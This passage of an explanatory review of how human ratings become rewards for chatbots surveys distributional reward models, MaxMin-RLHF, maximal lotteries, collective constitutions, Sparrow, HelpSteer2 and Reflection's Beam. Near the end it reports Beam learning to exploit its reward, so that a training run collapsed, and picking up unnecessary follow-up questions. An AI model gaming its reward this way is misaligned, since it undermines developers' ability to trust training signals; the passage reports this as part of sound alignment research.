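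Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the reward model learn the cutoffs between rating options. Suppose reply A scores 1 point more than reply B, and the learned cutoffs are 0.5 for "slightly better" and 2 for "significantly better". The model gives a 27% chance that a rater will call A significantly better, a 35% chance of slightly better, and a 38% chance that the rater will see no difference or prefer B. The method matched or beat the hand-tuned ones on several benchmarks, and its predictions were within one step of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. Because all raters share the same cutoffs, the method can't show whether two people mean the same thing by "slightly".

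A finer rating scale doesn't always improve training when a language model supplies the scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a 7-point scale did no better than a 5-point one on a benchmark of health conversations (0.254 against 0.263). In *CoRPO* (2025), replacing a 0–10 scale with one of four values raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. *CoRPO* used a GRPO-style method, which can amplify trivial score differences, so the coarser scale may have helped by removing them. A finer scale is useful only if raters or judges can use the extra points reliably.

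### DPO and GRPO on the same ratings

In their final experiment, Ali and colleagues combined the ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness and compared two training algorithms, DPO and GRPO. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, about eight times as much as GRPO (0.020), and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, about three times as much as GRPO (0.029).

This is not good evidence that DPO is better in general. GRPO samples new replies during training, and no participant had rated them. Ali and colleagues explain how they converted ratings into rewards, from 1 for "strongly disagree" that a reply is toxic to 0 for "strongly agree", but not how they assigned ratings to the new replies. If those rewards were poor, GRPO would do badly even if the method itself is good.

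The DPO results also show that the two qualities were closely linked in this data. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068. Training on emotional awareness ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and reduced toxicity by about 0.146. The chatbots probably learned to avoid the worst replies, which were both cruel and insensitive.

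### Why lower toxicity is not fair representation

Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives makes chatbots safer, so developers don't have to trade safety for inclusion. Their own experiment with separate groups points to a problem with this argument. They trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups and compared the results:

- Models that learned from women's toxicity ratings were less toxic than those that learned from men's, by 0.035.
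- Models that learned from liberals' ratings of emotional awareness showed it in about 5 more replies per 100 than those that learned from conservatives' ratings.
- Models that learned from White participants' ratings also showed it in about 5 more replies per 100 than those that learned from Black participants' ratings.

A developer who cared only about these two scores would therefore discard the ratings from men, conservatives and Black participants, even though the chatbot would then represent fewer people.

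The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Black participants may value a way of responding to emotion that GPT-4o-mini doesn't score as emotionally aware, so a chatbot that learned it could suit them better and still get a lower score. Stricter or more lenient rating by one group doesn't easily explain the gap, because DPO trains only on which of two replies a group rated higher. Adding one point to all of a group's ratings would produce the same chatbot. The groups may have ranked the replies differently, but the gap could also be due to chance, since the 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of emotional awareness and the matching set from White participants could be no larger.

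*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives three definitions of a chatbot that serves people with different values. The chatbot can present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would. A chatbot can have a toxicity score of zero and do none of these. For example, one that always answers the message about the sister with polite, practical advice isn't toxic, but it never gives sympathy to the people who wanted it.

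To test whether keeping every rating is fairer, researchers would have to ask members of each group to judge the trained chatbots, then check whether the least satisfied group was better off than after a majority vote. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only the replies used for training. On the third kind of pluralism, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many studies measure how far chatbots' answers differ from the spread of human values, but few try to train a chatbot to match it.

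## Methods that avoid a single pooled reward

Keeping every rating in the training data has limited benefit if the reward model still gives each reply a single score. Researchers have tried several alternatives. Some methods predict how much opinions vary, some prioritize the group a chatbot serves worst, and some compare replies without scoring them. Others learn a reward for each person, look for approval across opposing groups, or collect written principles from the public.

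These methods differ most on replies that divide people. Suppose one reply to the message about the sister is "Only you can know whether it's the right time to write." Sixty percent of users find it respectful and would rate it 9 out of 10, while the other 40% find it evasive and would rate it 3. A second reply recommends a short letter, and everyone would rate it 6. The first reply wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry scores it higher.

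### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply. In the simpler of two versions, it predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The deferential reply has an average of 6.6 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, while the letter has 6 and 0. The formula then predicts that 58% of people prefer the deferential reply, close to the true 60%. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two separate camps.

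Training on the average would still favour the deferential reply. To avoid divisive replies, the researchers instead rank replies by the first percentile of their predicted scores, the level that only 1% fall below. This level is about −0.2 for the deferential reply and 6 for the letter, so the letter ranks higher.

In a test on HH-RLHF, the differences between replies explained 89% of the predicted variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The model therefore detected a conflict without any information that raters were applying two standards.

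On the prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, the ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The fixed-score version did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by their average score and 13% when it ranked them by the first percentile. Modelling the spread therefore helped only when the model used the low end of that spread to rank replies. Ranking this way also made it slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

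Cautious ranking can also penalise a reply because some users value it highly. Suppose one user in five values a reply at 10 and everyone else values it at 5. A bell curve with the same average and spread has a first percentile of about 1.3, so the reply would rank below one that everyone values at 4, even though every user prefers the first. Information about Pell Grants could be ranked too low for this reason. The fixed-score version avoids the problem if it learns the true distribution.

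Pairwise choices also give little information about spread. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices. The multiplication also doesn't change which reply to a message has the highest first percentile. But raters only compare replies to the same message, so the multiplier could differ between messages, and a developer couldn't reliably tell which messages are the most divisive.

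One method adds two labels to each reply, recording whether it clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8. If a reply has an 84% chance of clearing the low threshold and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, its average score must be 6 and its standard deviation 2. If the chances are 98% and 2%, the average is still 6 but the standard deviation is about 1.

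When DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied these labels, the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. On a test built from people's own choices, its accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with soft labels reached 59.3%. None of the competing models received the extra labels, so some of the improvement may come from information about reply quality in DeepSeek's labels rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

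A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show that users gave the deferential reply either 9 or 3 and never 6. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a score. Repeating this produces many scores for one reply, which can cluster around two values. The paper reports that the scores form more distinct peaks where human raters disagree more, and that chatbots trained with this reward improved. The method needs extra computation for every reply. In the main benchmark tests, the researchers also averaged each reply's scores into one number, which would favour the deferential reply again.

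### Estimating how widely people would accept a reply

An earlier method, from *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), aims directly at broad acceptance. It uses labels from only two to four experts to estimate what share of all people would find a reply acceptable. The starting estimate is the share of experts who chose each label. The model multiplies that share by its own probability of the label for this reply, then divides by how often it predicts the label overall.

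For example, suppose two experts split evenly on a reply, and the model gives that reply an 80% chance of being acceptable and rates 60% of all replies acceptable. The weights are 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 for acceptable and 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4 for unacceptable. Dividing the first weight by their sum gives a new estimate of 73%. The chatbot then writes ten candidate replies to each message, and training makes those with higher estimates more likely. The chatbot would learn to recommend the letter, which everyone accepts, over the reply that 40% find evasive.

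The researchers tested the method on emotional-support conversations, where human raters imagined being the person in distress. On a 5-point scale, overall quality rose from 2.60 to 2.64. The raters also guessed how many people each reply would help, and that score rose from 2.69 to 2.78. A version trained on majority votes reached 2.76, so modelling disagreement added very little. Another drawback is that the method, by design, gives a low score to a reply that a minority badly needs.

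Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but make the gap between two scores depend on how much people are likely to disagree. They call this reward regularisation. Llama 3 judges each pair of replies ten times, and the training loss becomes

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ is now the Bradley-Terry function that turns a score difference into a probability. The margin m is 1 if all ten judgements agree and 0 if they split five to five. With a six-to-four split, m is 0.2. The deferential reply would still beat the letter, but training would demand a smaller gap than for a unanimous choice.

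To test this, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. For requests with more than one good answer, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For requests with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but its size is very uncertain because only 25 of the pairs came from PRISM. The margin may not explain the whole improvement, because the researchers trained and tuned the new model themselves but downloaded the one they compared it with.

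The method saves the cost of new raters, but it depends on how well Llama 3 can predict where people disagree. Ten samples from one model are not equivalent to ratings from ten people, and Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge can miss disagreements among people. The method is one of the few here with a close counterpart in a released chatbot. Meta used a related margin for its Llama 2 chatbots, but based it on how strongly human raters preferred a reply.

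### Protecting the worst-served group

A pooled reward serves a group less well as its share of the raters shrinks. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a version of this for linear reward models, and propose training the chatbot to maximise

the smallest value, over all groups u, of the average of r_u(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each group has its own reward r_u. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats. Then, at each step of chatbot training, it raises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward. The deferential reply has a reward of 3 for its critics and the letter has a reward of 6 for everyone, so the chatbot would learn to recommend the letter.

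In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters with two sets of preferences, and the method sorted them all correctly by the fourth round. The researchers also trained ordinary reward models on groups of unequal size. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The chatbots showed a similar pattern when GPT-4 compared them with the original model. On one pair of preferences, the chatbot trained on a ten-to-one mixture won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin chatbot won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The win rate by the majority's standard did not fall, but the test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Simulated raters with two fixed sets of preferences are also much easier to sort than real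 people, whose tastes differ by degrees.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can be both, so the chatbot could satisfy everyone. It can't do that when one group wants deference and another wants a direct answer. Then the worst-off group determines the outcome, however small it is, even if this makes the responses much worse for everyone else.

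The formula requires comparing rewards across groups, but pairwise choices don't put those rewards on a common scale, so developers have to do that separately. For example, adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the group would then probably never count as the worst off.

### Comparing replies without scoring them

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores altogether. A model reads two replies and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent majorities that form a loop. Halpern and colleagues give the objective as choosing the chatbot π that maximises

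the smallest value, over all rival chatbots π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

In practice, the chatbot trains against versions of itself. For a single message with a fixed list of replies and no drift penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, which gives each reply a probability of being chosen such that no other set of probabilities can beat it on average. In the earlier Condorcet cycle, the lottery gives Reasoned, Mixed and Warm a one-in-three chance each. Adding an exact copy of Warm would only split Warm's share, though near-copies can still change the result.

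The lottery doesn't protect minorities when there is a clear majority. The deferential reply beats the letter 60 to 40, so the lottery always picks it, and the 40% who find it evasive never get the letter. The argument for the method is about how well it serves the average user. According to Halpern and colleagues, Nash learning keeps its low worst-case distortion even under a drift penalty, when compared only with chatbots that drift no further from the starting point. However, developers need a reliable model of pairwise preferences and a more complicated training process, and they lose the simple score that lets them check why one reply beat another.

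Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, tested lotteries on real votes, though they chose among existing chatbots instead of training a new one. They found that an ordinary maximal lottery can serve some groups badly, and that small changes in the mix of voters can change the lottery sharply. Their robust lottery maximises the worst win rate possible when up to a chosen share of the voting weight can move between groups. A share of zero gives an ordinary lottery, while at 100% only the group with the worst result counts. The guaranteed win rate can't exceed 50%, since any lottery ties with itself.

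The researchers compared 15 chatbots on HUMAINE and grouped voters by ethnicity. On votes held back for testing, as the lottery became more cautious, the win rate rose in the worst-served groups and fell slightly in the best-served groups. The smallest group cast only 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of chatbots, so its preferences are uncertain. They also tried political groups but not age groups, even though age divided HUMAINE's participants much more than politics or ethnicity did.

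On votes from LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, the ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. When the researchers grouped votes by the language of the prompt, the robust lottery divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate for the worst-off language group, but a Polish speaker, for example, can still draw a chatbot that suits them poorly. Neither Khalaf and colleagues nor Halpern and colleagues name a commercial chatbot that uses Nash learning or lotteries.

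Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which preserves disagreement among raters by fitting a small set of reward models so that the share of models scoring one reply above another matches the share of people who prefer it. With five models, three would score the deferential reply higher and two would score the letter higher. A chatbot that follows one of the five at random would give each reply about as often as people prefer it. But the choice would not depend on who is asking, so many people would get the reply they like less.

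### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models try to match each user with the right reply. Few people supply enough ratings to train a model of their own, so most methods learn a handful of shared rewards and estimate how much each user cares about them:

r(user, x, y) = w₁(user) × r₁(x, y) + w₂(user) × r₂(x, y) + …

If one shared reward favours deference and another favours direct advice, a few ratings from a user shift that user's weights towards one or the other. In the example, 60% of users would get the deferential reply and 40% would get the letter. Their average satisfaction would be 7.8 out of 10, higher than if everyone got the same reply.

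The gains with real users have been much smaller so far. In *PRISM-X*, the chatbot that adapted to each participant's own ratings had only a small and uncertain lead over the one trained on everyone's ratings. The main drawback is the amount of data needed from each person, since a handful of conversations is too few to estimate someone's tastes reliably.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold, and they cite calls to limit it. Hostility is a particular concern, though the PRISM results suggest that a reward model fitted to toxic users' ratings would weaken the penalty for hostility without reversing it. The risk grows if the chatbot has become ruder and offers two rude replies, because the user cannot show a preference for civility by choosing either one. A developer could reduce this risk by letting each user's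 ratings change the length and formality of replies while keeping the same penalty for abuse for everyone.

Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT personalise their replies, but the features that companies describe publicly mostly work by adding saved memories and the user's instructions to the conversation, which doesn't require a reward model for each user.

### Approval across opposed groups

Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Users rate notes that other users have written, and the system models each rating as

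rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the overall average and i_user is how generous the user is. The two f terms measure viewpoint, which the system infers from how people have rated other notes, not from their demographics. If a note appeals mainly to one side, the product f_user × f_note accounts for its high ratings. The term i_note is the remaining approval, which doesn't depend on viewpoint, and a note appears on a post only if its i_note is high.

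This differs from a majority vote. Suppose raters fall into two groups, with 60% in the larger one. One reply has the approval of 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or 58% of all raters. A second reply has 55% approval in both groups. A majority vote or an average picks the first reply, but a system that gives the groups equal weight picks the second, because the first averages only 50% across the groups. The deferential reply to the message about the sister would lose to the letter for the same reason, if the people who find it evasive also tend to disagree with its supporters about other replies.

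Researchers have begun to use this signal to produce text as well as rank it. In *Supernotes* (2024), a language model combined existing notes into new ones, and a model of how different users rate notes selected the most promising. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training AI note writers on community ratings. X began a trial of AI-written notes that year, and people still decide which notes appear.

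This method would be difficult to apply to private chats because usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply, while thousands can rate the same public note. A developer would have to pay people with different views to rate shared examples, or predict their ratings. The method also leaves out anything that one side firmly rejects, even if it is true or a minority needs it. X uses the system to select notes, but this is not evidence that anyone has trained a general-purpose chatbot this way.

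### Principles chosen through public input

Developers can also ask people to agree on rules instead of rating replies. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote.

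The organisers favoured statements with support in every opinion group. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in another scores 0.09, while one with 55% in both scores about 0.30. They left out statements that divided the groups, so the chatbot mostly had no rule on subjects where the groups disagreed.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later credited this research when it added just one principle from the public constitution, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

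In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to sensitive questions, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its staff chose some of them to adopt.

Written principles are easier to read and debate than a reward model, but people can agree on a principle and still disagree about a reply. Both camps in the example might support "respect the user's choices" and "answer the question the user asked". The deferential reply follows the first principle, but its critics think it breaks the second. As Halpern and colleagues note, someone still has to decide what to do when principles conflict. When a language model applies the principles during training, the model makes that decision.

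## How ratings of separate qualities are combined into one reward

Some developers settle conflicts between principles by scoring each quality of a reply separately and combining the scores into one reward. The formula determines trade-offs that an overall rating leaves to each rater, such as how much clarity a chatbot should give up for better coverage. DeepMind, NVIDIA and the AI company Reflection have each published such a method, and they set the weights in very different ways.

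### Sparrow's preference score and 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In a second, they were given a rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. Some of the 23 rules were about manner, and barred Sparrow from claiming feelings, building a relationship with the user or making assumptions about them.

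One reward model learned to predict which reply raters would prefer, and another learned to predict whether Sparrow had followed a given rule. Training then maximised

preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and invalid formatting

The researchers first normalised the scores, so that each had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the rule scores still affects the reward less than the preference score does, because an average of many scores varies less than a single score. If the 23 rule scores were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.21. A reply that scores three standard deviations worse on one rule lowers that average by 3/23, or 0.13, and a slightly higher preference score can make up for that. For example, if Sparrow told the user with the estranged sister "I feel your loss too", it would break the rule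 about feelings but could still earn a higher reward if raters found the reply a little kinder.

Sparrow used a stricter formula when it chose among eight candidate replies to show the user. Glaese and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of following each rule and took the nth root, where n is the number of rules. With 23 rules, a reply with a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the others keeps 82% of its score. An ordinary average would leave it with 96%.

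Training on the preference score alone made raters like Sparrow's replies more but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule scores and training on hostile conversations reduced the violations, and the final version broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. It improved little on insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, partly because the researchers had collected less data on them to protect raters' well-being. Many of the raters who chose between replies had also never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing.

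### HelpSteer2's ratings and choices

For NVIDIA's dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 Americans rate replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learned to predict all five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined three of them:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

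If two replies both score 4 on the third quality, one rated 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness gets 6.8, and one rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness gets 6.95, so a point of correctness is worth more than a point of helpfulness. The researchers, not the raters, chose the weights, picking those that best separated good replies from bad ones on RewardBench, a test in which every question has one designated right answer. The weights on helpfulness and correctness largely reward the same thing, because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94.

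The people who rated the replies also chose between them, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used these choices to test whether ratings or choices make a better training signal.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
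| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong ones counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well, and the combination did best. Rating five qualities worked no better than rating helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had tuned the weights of the five on RewardBench itself. They point out that a single rating also avoids conflicts between the five. But separate ratings can help a developer see why a reply scored badly, a benefit RewardBench doesn't measure.

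HelpSteer2 provides little evidence about the value of kindness. Its guidelines told raters choosing between replies to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter reply, all else being equal. Only about 0.5% of the raters' explanations for their choices mentioned empathy, and 0.6% mentioned politeness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines kept raters focused on substance. A reward model trained on these choices would learn little preference for a compassionate reply about the sister over a cold one with the same advice.

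### The nine qualities Reflection measured

*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company turned ratings of conversation into a reward. Raters judged nine qualities on a 5-point scale. The table paraphrases Reflection's definitions and adds invented examples of faults in a reply to the message about the sister.

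| Quality | What raters judged | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Handles sensitive subjects responsibly without refusing too much | Refuses to discuss family conflict |
| Correctness | Is accurate and suitably confident | Promises that the sister will reply |
| Constraint following | Keeps to explicit instructions | Writes a page when the user asked for one line |
| Intent understanding | Grasps what the user wants, including unstated needs | Answers "yes" and misses the grief |
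| Coverage | Deals with every relevant part in enough depth | Recommends a letter but not what to put in it |
| Proactivity | Anticipates needs without overstepping | Drafts letters to the whole family |
| Focus | Avoids tangents, filler and repetition | Explains the history of funerals |
| Clarity | Is logical and easy to follow, without too much formatting | Splits two sentences of advice into headed lists |
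| Tone | Suits the occasion | Lectures the user about forgiveness |

Compassion and respect have no row of their own. They can affect the ratings for tone and intent understanding, but a reply can avoid being robotic, preachy or condescending without being especially warm. Curiosity has no row either. A reply that asks a question may lose points for coverage or focus.

Five people rated each pair of replies and recorded which one they preferred. One reply came from Beam or another model, and the other came from a fixed comparison model, which Reflection calls an anchor. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new ratings on 200 to 300 prompts, using replies from the latest version of the model. Older replies can't show a way of gaming the reward that the model has only just learned.

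### What the three closest ratings leave out

Reflection collected judgements from five people and averaged the three that agreed most. If the ratings are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the label is the average of 5, 5 and 4, which is 4.67, while the average of all five is 3.4. A reply that two of the five people disliked can therefore get almost the same label as one that all five rated 5.

The label can also change abruptly when one rating changes. If the person who gave a 4 had given a 2, the ratings would be 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1. The three closest would now be 2, 2 and 1, so the label would fall from 4.67 to 1.67, while the average would fall only from 3.4 to 3.

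When people form two camps, the rule works like a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people would give a reply 5 and the other 40% would give it 2. In 68% of panels of five, at least three people come from the larger camp, so the label is 5. In the rest, it is 2. Neither label is close to the true average of 3.8. A second reply that everyone rates 4 has a higher average but would lose to the divisive one in 68% of panels.

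The rule makes sense when the two outlying ratings are careless, but it is riskier when those raters have noticed something. If 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 are ratings of correctness, the last two raters may be the only ones who spotted a factual error. If they are ratings of tone, those two may simply dislike being comforted by a chatbot, and rating more carefully would not change their scores. In both cases the label leaves out their objections, which a developer would most want to know about.

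NVIDIA used the same rule for HelpSteer2. Three people rated each reply, and two more did so if the first three disagreed widely on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three closest ratings and dropped the roughly 10% of samples where even those differed by more than two points. Together with other quality checks, this excluded about half of the ratings. Wang and colleagues report that agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.791, though clearer guidelines also contributed. For the choices between replies, keeping the three closest ratings and dropping pairs whose ratings were still far apart raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 with no change to the guidelines.

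Much of that second rise is automatic. If five people clicked at random on a 5-point scale, at least three of their ratings would fall within one point of each other 89% of the time. When a developer keeps only the ratings that agree, their agreement is therefore very weak evidence that people agree.

The best evidence for the filter is that it improved NVIDIA's reward model. The model was trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on weighted choices, and with the filter it scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Keeping the pairs with widely spread judgements lowered the score to 92.7, and also using all the judgements, instead of the three closest, lowered it to 92.3. But each RewardBench question has only one accepted answer, so these scores can show that the filter removes noise but not what else it removes.

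Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those from samples that the published dataset left out. In 15% of pairs, some raters clearly preferred one reply and others clearly preferred the other. Reward models trained on the combined labels favoured one reply in these disputed pairs about as decisively as in pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual judgement didn't solve the problem, because the models still gave each reply a single score. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement between raters therefore has to change both the labels and the reward model.

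### One quality factor and shifting weights

Reflection argued for using a single reward based on a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why different ratings rise and fall together. The analysis found one dominant factor, which the company calls quality. Its correlation with overall preference was 0.95, so it accounts for about 90% of the variation in overall preference. Reflection says this matches the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply one score.

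But ratings of different qualities can be correlated even when raters disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of raters give a reasoned reply 5 on all nine qualities and a warm reply 2 on all nine, while the other 40% do the reverse. The nine ratings are then perfectly correlated, and one factor predicts each person's preference perfectly, even though the two groups disagree on every quality. The factor shows that a single number can summarise one person's view of a reply. A pooled reward also needs that number to be similar for different people, and testing this means comparing raters.

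A single factor can also come from how people fill in forms. Someone who likes a reply may give it high marks for everything, as HUMAINE's participants seem to have done. Reflection's raters scored nine qualities and stated an overall preference for the same pair, so a general impression could have influenced all ten answers.

Discarding the ratings that disagree most could make the factor look even stronger. Suppose all five people rate a reply 5 for correctness, but rate its tone 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The average for tone is 1.6 points below the average for correctness. If only the three closest ratings are kept, the gap shrinks to 0.33. But filtering would widen the gap if the tone ratings were 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1. Whether the filter strengthened the factor overall also depends on whether Reflection analysed the individual ratings or the filtered labels. Running the analysis on both would show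 whether it did.

The weights of the nine qualities also changed during training. Coverage had the most influence on overall preference with early, weaker versions of the model, but as the model improved, it mattered less and focus mattered more. People's tastes may not have changed, although Reflection describes this as a drift in human preferences. Once nearly every reply covers the whole question, coverage can no longer explain why people prefer one reply to another.

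Suppose people always value coverage and focus equally, and the two vary independently. If the standard deviation of coverage across replies is twice that of focus, coverage accounts for 80% of the variation in overall preference. If later replies all have good coverage but some ramble, so that focus has twice the standard deviation of coverage, coverage accounts for only 20%. A developer who looked only at these percentages might conclude that users had stopped caring about coverage and train the chatbot to give thin answers.

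NVIDIA had already seen a similar change between its first HelpSteer dataset and HelpSteer2. The average coherence score rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 4, and the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to the overall judgement once almost every reply is coherent. The two datasets used different prompts and different models, so better replies may not explain the whole change.

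In both cases, a formula fitted to an early model would have been out of date for a later one, which is a good reason to keep collecting ratings. This also complicates the idea of a single quality factor, because what makes up "quality" depends on which replies people are comparing.

### From ratings to a reward

Reflection used its raters' scores to calibrate an LLM judge, which scored replies during training because human rating would have been far too slow. For each prompt, the judge compared Beam's reply with a fixed anchor reply, taking the nine qualities into account, and chose one of five levels, from strongly against Beam's reply to strongly in its favour. Reflection converted the levels to a scale from 0 to 1 and trained Beam with GRPO. If the levels were evenly spaced, a slight win over the anchor would score 0.75.

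No formula combines the nine scores here, so there are no published weights like NVIDIA's. Instead, Beam's judge weighs the qualities each time it reads a pair. This lets it treat a message about a funeral differently from one about a spreadsheet, which fixed weights can't do. But it also makes the trade-offs hard to inspect, because nobody can look up how much focus the judge would give up for a kinder tone.

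Reflection tried two alternatives. When the judge scored each reply on its own, the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the scale. When the company used the judge's internal probabilities instead of its verdicts, replies got almost the maximum reward for trivial improvements. Using five levels avoided both problems. It also keeps GRPO from amplifying trivial differences, because two nearly identical replies usually get the same level.

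The anchor had to be hard to beat, because if Beam easily beat it every time, every reply in a group would get the top score and GRPO would have no training signal. Replies from mid-sized models became too easy to beat by the end of training. Reflection also checked the facts in each anchor and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which it had no accurate, up-to-date reply.

LLM judges can favour whichever reply they read first. Reflection fixed the order for each prompt, so the judge always read Beam's reply either first or second. If Beam's reply comes first and the judge rates the first reply one level too high, all of Beam's replies to that prompt get the same bonus, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average. The correction isn't perfect, because a reply that already deserves the top level can't be rated any higher. The judge also favoured longer replies, so Reflection subtracted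 a penalty that grew with length.

This part of training used only the first message of each conversation, which put replies that ask questions at a disadvantage. When reply B asks whether the sister has given any sign of wanting contact, the benefit comes in the next reply, after the user has answered. The judge never saw that next reply, so it could reward the question for sounding considerate but not for leading to better advice.

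### A collapsed run and unwanted questions

Reflection tracked Beam's progress with a separately calibrated judge, which compared models on 455 prompts and gave each an Elo score, a rating like those used in chess. In the first run, Beam's score rose, peaked early and then collapsed because the model had learned to exploit its reward. If the company had watched only the reward, this run could have looked like a success. In a second run, with stronger judges and anchors, the score levelled off early. Reflection then fixed the remaining exploits, and in the third run the score rose throughout training.

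Another problem came from a different part of training, in which Beam used software tools to help simulated users, such as a customer with a request. Some of these users held back information until Beam asked for it, so asking follow-up questions was right. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation.

Reflection responded by using two automatic graders. One checked for unnecessary content, including follow-up questions and self-validation. The other checked for withheld content, as when a reply asked for clarification instead of answering or refused without good reason. Each fault multiplied the reward by a factor below 1, which Reflection set according to how often human raters agreed that the fault was real. For example, if the factor were 0.8, a reply with one fault that earned 0.75 from the judge would get 0.6.

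Multiplying makes the penalty proportional to the reward, whereas Sparrow's formula subtracts the same amount from good and bad replies. The penalties reduced unwanted questions but might also discourage useful ones, depending largely on how well the graders tell the two apart. A question that replaces an answer is usually annoying, but for someone unsure whether to write to an estranged sister, a question could be the most helpful part of the reply.

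Small advantages of this kind can spread through a chatbot's behaviour, and Reflection worked out roughly how fast. Let π be the share of replies that show a habit, and g the habit's advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations. The log-odds of the habit then change at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

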